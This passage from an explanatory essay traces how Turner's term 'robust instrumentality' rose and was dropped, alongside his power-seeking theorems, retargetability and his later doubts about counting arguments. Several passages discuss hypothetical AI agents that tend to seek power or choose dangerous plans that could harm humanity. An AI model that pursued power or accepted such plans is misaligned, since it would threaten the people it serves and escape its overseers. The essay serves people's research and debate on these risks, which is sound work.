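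Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further and replaces optimality with "retargetability". A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. One example is a satisficer, an agent that picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. Suppose a satisficer in the left/right environment accepts any final state with a reward of at least 0.5, and the rewards 0.2, 0.6 and 1 are assigned as before. In two of the six assignments, both acceptable states are on the right, so it always goes right. In the other four, one acceptable state is on each side, so it is equally likely to go either way, and no assignment makes left more likely. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that goes left regardless of its reward function, because that agent isn't retargetable.

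The dissertation also gives lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, showing that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake. For an optimal agent that cares only about the long run, having nine final states on the right and one on the left would raise the share favouring right from 2/3 to 9/10, which is closer to what most people would call robust.

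Whether trained systems are retargetable in the required way is an empirical question. Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument. Ngo had already raised the possibility that training is good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. Systems could then do well on almost any reward function without developing convergent instrumental goals.

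## What became of the term?

"Robust instrumentality" was a formal term in Turner's paper for about six months. By 2022 he had given up on it, and almost nobody else had adopted it. The wording of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* changed from version to version:

| Version | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 June 2020 | "instrumental convergence" |
| 6 | 2 December 2020 | "robust instrumentality", as a formal definition and as the proposed name for Bostrom's thesis |
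| 7 | 1 June 2021 | "instrumental convergence" for the thesis, with "robustly instrumental" still in the related-work section |
| 8 | 23 October 2021 | "convergently instrumental", as in later versions |

### How the formal term came and went

The old name once had a formal definition too, but for something slightly different. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, defined instrumental convergence as either present or absent in the part of an environment an agent can reach. It is present if, at some point ahead of the agent and at some discount rate, one move is optimal for more reward functions than another. Turner and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when the share of reward functions favouring some path changes with the discount rate.

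The left/right environment counts as having instrumental convergence because, with uniform rewards, the share of reward functions favouring left falls from a half to a third as the discount rate γ goes from 0 to 1. If the agent could instead step straight from the start to A, B or C, each would be best for a third of reward functions at every discount rate, and there would be no instrumental convergence. Version 6 changed the meaning as well as the name, because "more robustly instrumental" ranks one action above another.

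The earlier text also suggests an answer to Critch's question about what is converging. Turner and colleagues remark that, loosely speaking, more instrumental convergence means lower entropy in the distribution of optimal policies. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, so lower entropy means that the best policies for different goals bunch together, whether or not any agent learns them.

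They also point out that economists study a similar idea, called "turnpike theory", that some paths of accumulation are more likely to be optimal. Drivers bound for different towns may share a turnpike, or toll road, for part of the journey. The image therefore fits plans that share a first stage and then separate, which "convergence" describes poorly.

Version 7 introduced the orbit results, which count how many rearrangements of a reward function favour an action, and "robust instrumentality" lost its formal role. Turner and colleagues state the new results, such as Proposition 6.9, directly in terms of power and optimality. This removed nothing from the theory, since "more robustly instrumental" had only meant "more likely to be optimal".

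The timing is odd, though, because the orbit results suit the word "robust" better than the old definition did. Definition 5.9 ranked actions under a single distribution of reward functions, and another distribution could reverse the ranking. An orbit result is about whether a comparison still holds when you rearrange the distribution in every possible way. If Turner and colleagues had used the term for these results, they could have said exactly what the instrumentality is robust to. The robustness would still have been weak, since "most" can mean as little as half.

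### The withdrawal

Turner's LessWrong post changed in a similar way. In December 2020 he announced a rewritten version, titled "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs", in *2019 Review Rewrite* (Turner, 2020). The rewrite included a section proposing the new name. Turner later removed that section and retitled the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He explained in a comment that the proposal "has not caught on", and copied the deleted section there for the record.

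Turner has gone back to "convergent", but he used to call actions "instrumentally convergent" and now prefers "convergently instrumental". He changed the order because the agent isn't "convergent for instrumental reasons", and he thinks it makes more sense to say that the instrumentality is convergent "in some sense". He rejected "instrumentally robust" in 2020 over the same complaint about word order, but he has since dropped the part of the argument that came from Critch. He doesn't say which sense of "convergent" he means, though the bunching of optimal policies would fit.

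"Convergently instrumental" seems a modest improvement, because readers who know the old name can guess what the new one means, and it is close to "convergent instrumental goal", a phrase that Tarsney and others use. But it is no clearer than "robustly instrumental" about whether an action is useful or optimal. Near the start of the retitled post, Turner applies it to strategies that help an agent under a wide range of utility functions (claim (a)). In a later heading, he equates convergently instrumental actions with those that are "more probable under optimality" (claim (b)).

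The old wording also survives in some places. *2019 Review Rewrite* still has "Robustly" in its title. In July 2021, Turner added a note to the main post saying that the post refers to version 6 of the paper. That version uses "robustly instrumental" where the post uses "convergently instrumental", so readers who follow the note to the proofs have to work out that the two terms describe the same property.

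### Did anyone else use it?

Apart from Turner and his co-authors on version 6, hardly anyone seems to have used the term except to discuss whether it was a good name, as Ngo did. In his review in the comments under Turner's post, for example, Wentworth calls the phenomenon "instrumental convergence" throughout. Turner wrote "robustly instrumental" in his reply, but Wentworth used "instrumental convergence" again in the next comment.

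Wentworth understood the theory, and Turner praised the review for its clear grasp of the work. The word "convergence" also suited Wentworth's point that agents with very different aims would compete for the same few resources, an idea that "robustness" would not convey.

Turner had guessed that AI alignment circles could switch within a year or two if researchers agreed that the new name was clearer and used it. They didn't, so his guess about speed was never tested. He and his co-authors removed the formal definition after six months and had replaced "robustly instrumental" in the paper within eleven months, so it is hard to say how the term would have done with more time. But there is no sign that it was gaining ground when Turner dropped it, and Ngo's point that so many people had already read Bostrom is probably enough to explain why it didn't catch on.

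### Current usage

The old name is still standard. Even Tarsney's 2025 paper uses "instrumental convergence", although it formalises the thesis in decision theory, where one might expect Critch's objection to have some force. Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but the claim may not predict much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

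Thorstad's 2026 critique and the 2026 benchmark by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also use the old name, "instrumental convergence", and LessWrong keeps its article under that name. Turner himself uses it in the title of one of his more recent posts, "No instrumental convergence without AI psychology".

In that post Turner also coins the term "success-conditioned convergence" for the claim that most plans by which an AI could achieve a very hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. He distinguishes this from instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals rather than most plans. Neither idea involves a limiting process, so Critch could have asked the same question about the new term, though Turner no longer seems to mind.

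Turner still cares about names. He has objected to "hyperstition" as a label for self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that AI systems may turn out badly because their training data describe AI as bad. He calls it a fun name that doesn't describe the concept to a new listener, and finds the same fault in "shard theory", a theory he helped develop about how learning agents form values. "Robust instrumentality" has a similar problem, since he admitted to Ngo that it was clearer only after someone explained it.

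### Turner's later view of the theorems

Turner has changed his mind much more about the theorems than about the name. When he added the 2023 warning that his post was "practically irrelevant to alignment", he also said he would add the same warning to other relevant posts in the series. He told readers to choose *Reward is not the optimization target* if they were going to read only one of his alignment posts. He argues there that, in many cases, reward works less like a goal than like a setting for how strongly each piece of experience changes the network.

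Turner has also said he wishes he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. He thought the research was better than nothing, but he couldn't imagine anyone later saying that alignment would have gone unsolved without it. He thinks more highly of the later work on retargetability, which drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. He thinks it might apply to realistic agents and is a better way to explain the concern to other machine learning researchers.

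Turner also doubts the kind of argument the theorems support. He has written that counting arguments are not valid unless they are grounded in the "neural net prior", the tendency of neural networks to learn some functions rather than others. The power-seeking theorems still hold as mathematics about optimal policies, but in his view their counts alone don't justify a prediction about trained systems. This position is close to Thorstad's criticism.

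In the post on AI psychology, Turner applies a similar idea to instrumental convergence itself. He was answering a claim by the LessWrong writer Zack Davis that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with AI psychology. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals and search methods.

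He imagines standing in a hallway with a few minutes to spare. Each end has a one-way door, with bananas behind one and apples behind the other. The building prevents him from eating both, but it doesn't determine which he will choose. Similarly, the world may make safe plans rarer than dangerous ones, or less likely to succeed, but whether an AI accepts a lower chance of success to stay safe depends on how it chooses. The theorems therefore need assumptions, such as retargetability, about how an AI turns goals into plans.

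One commenter objected that if most programs that build a mind-uploading device would also kill humanity, that seems worth knowing, even if weighting the programs differently would give a different answer. Turner responded that the weighting is still part of the claim, so one can't attribute the result to the space of programs alone. But he accepted that psychology explains more of the difficulty for some tasks than for others.

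The commenter's point is strongest when safe plans are very rare, because then an AI would have to be strongly disposed to look for one. Turner also allows that if a task had no safe way to succeed, as with torturing everyone forever, the danger would come from the task itself, whatever the AI's psychology.
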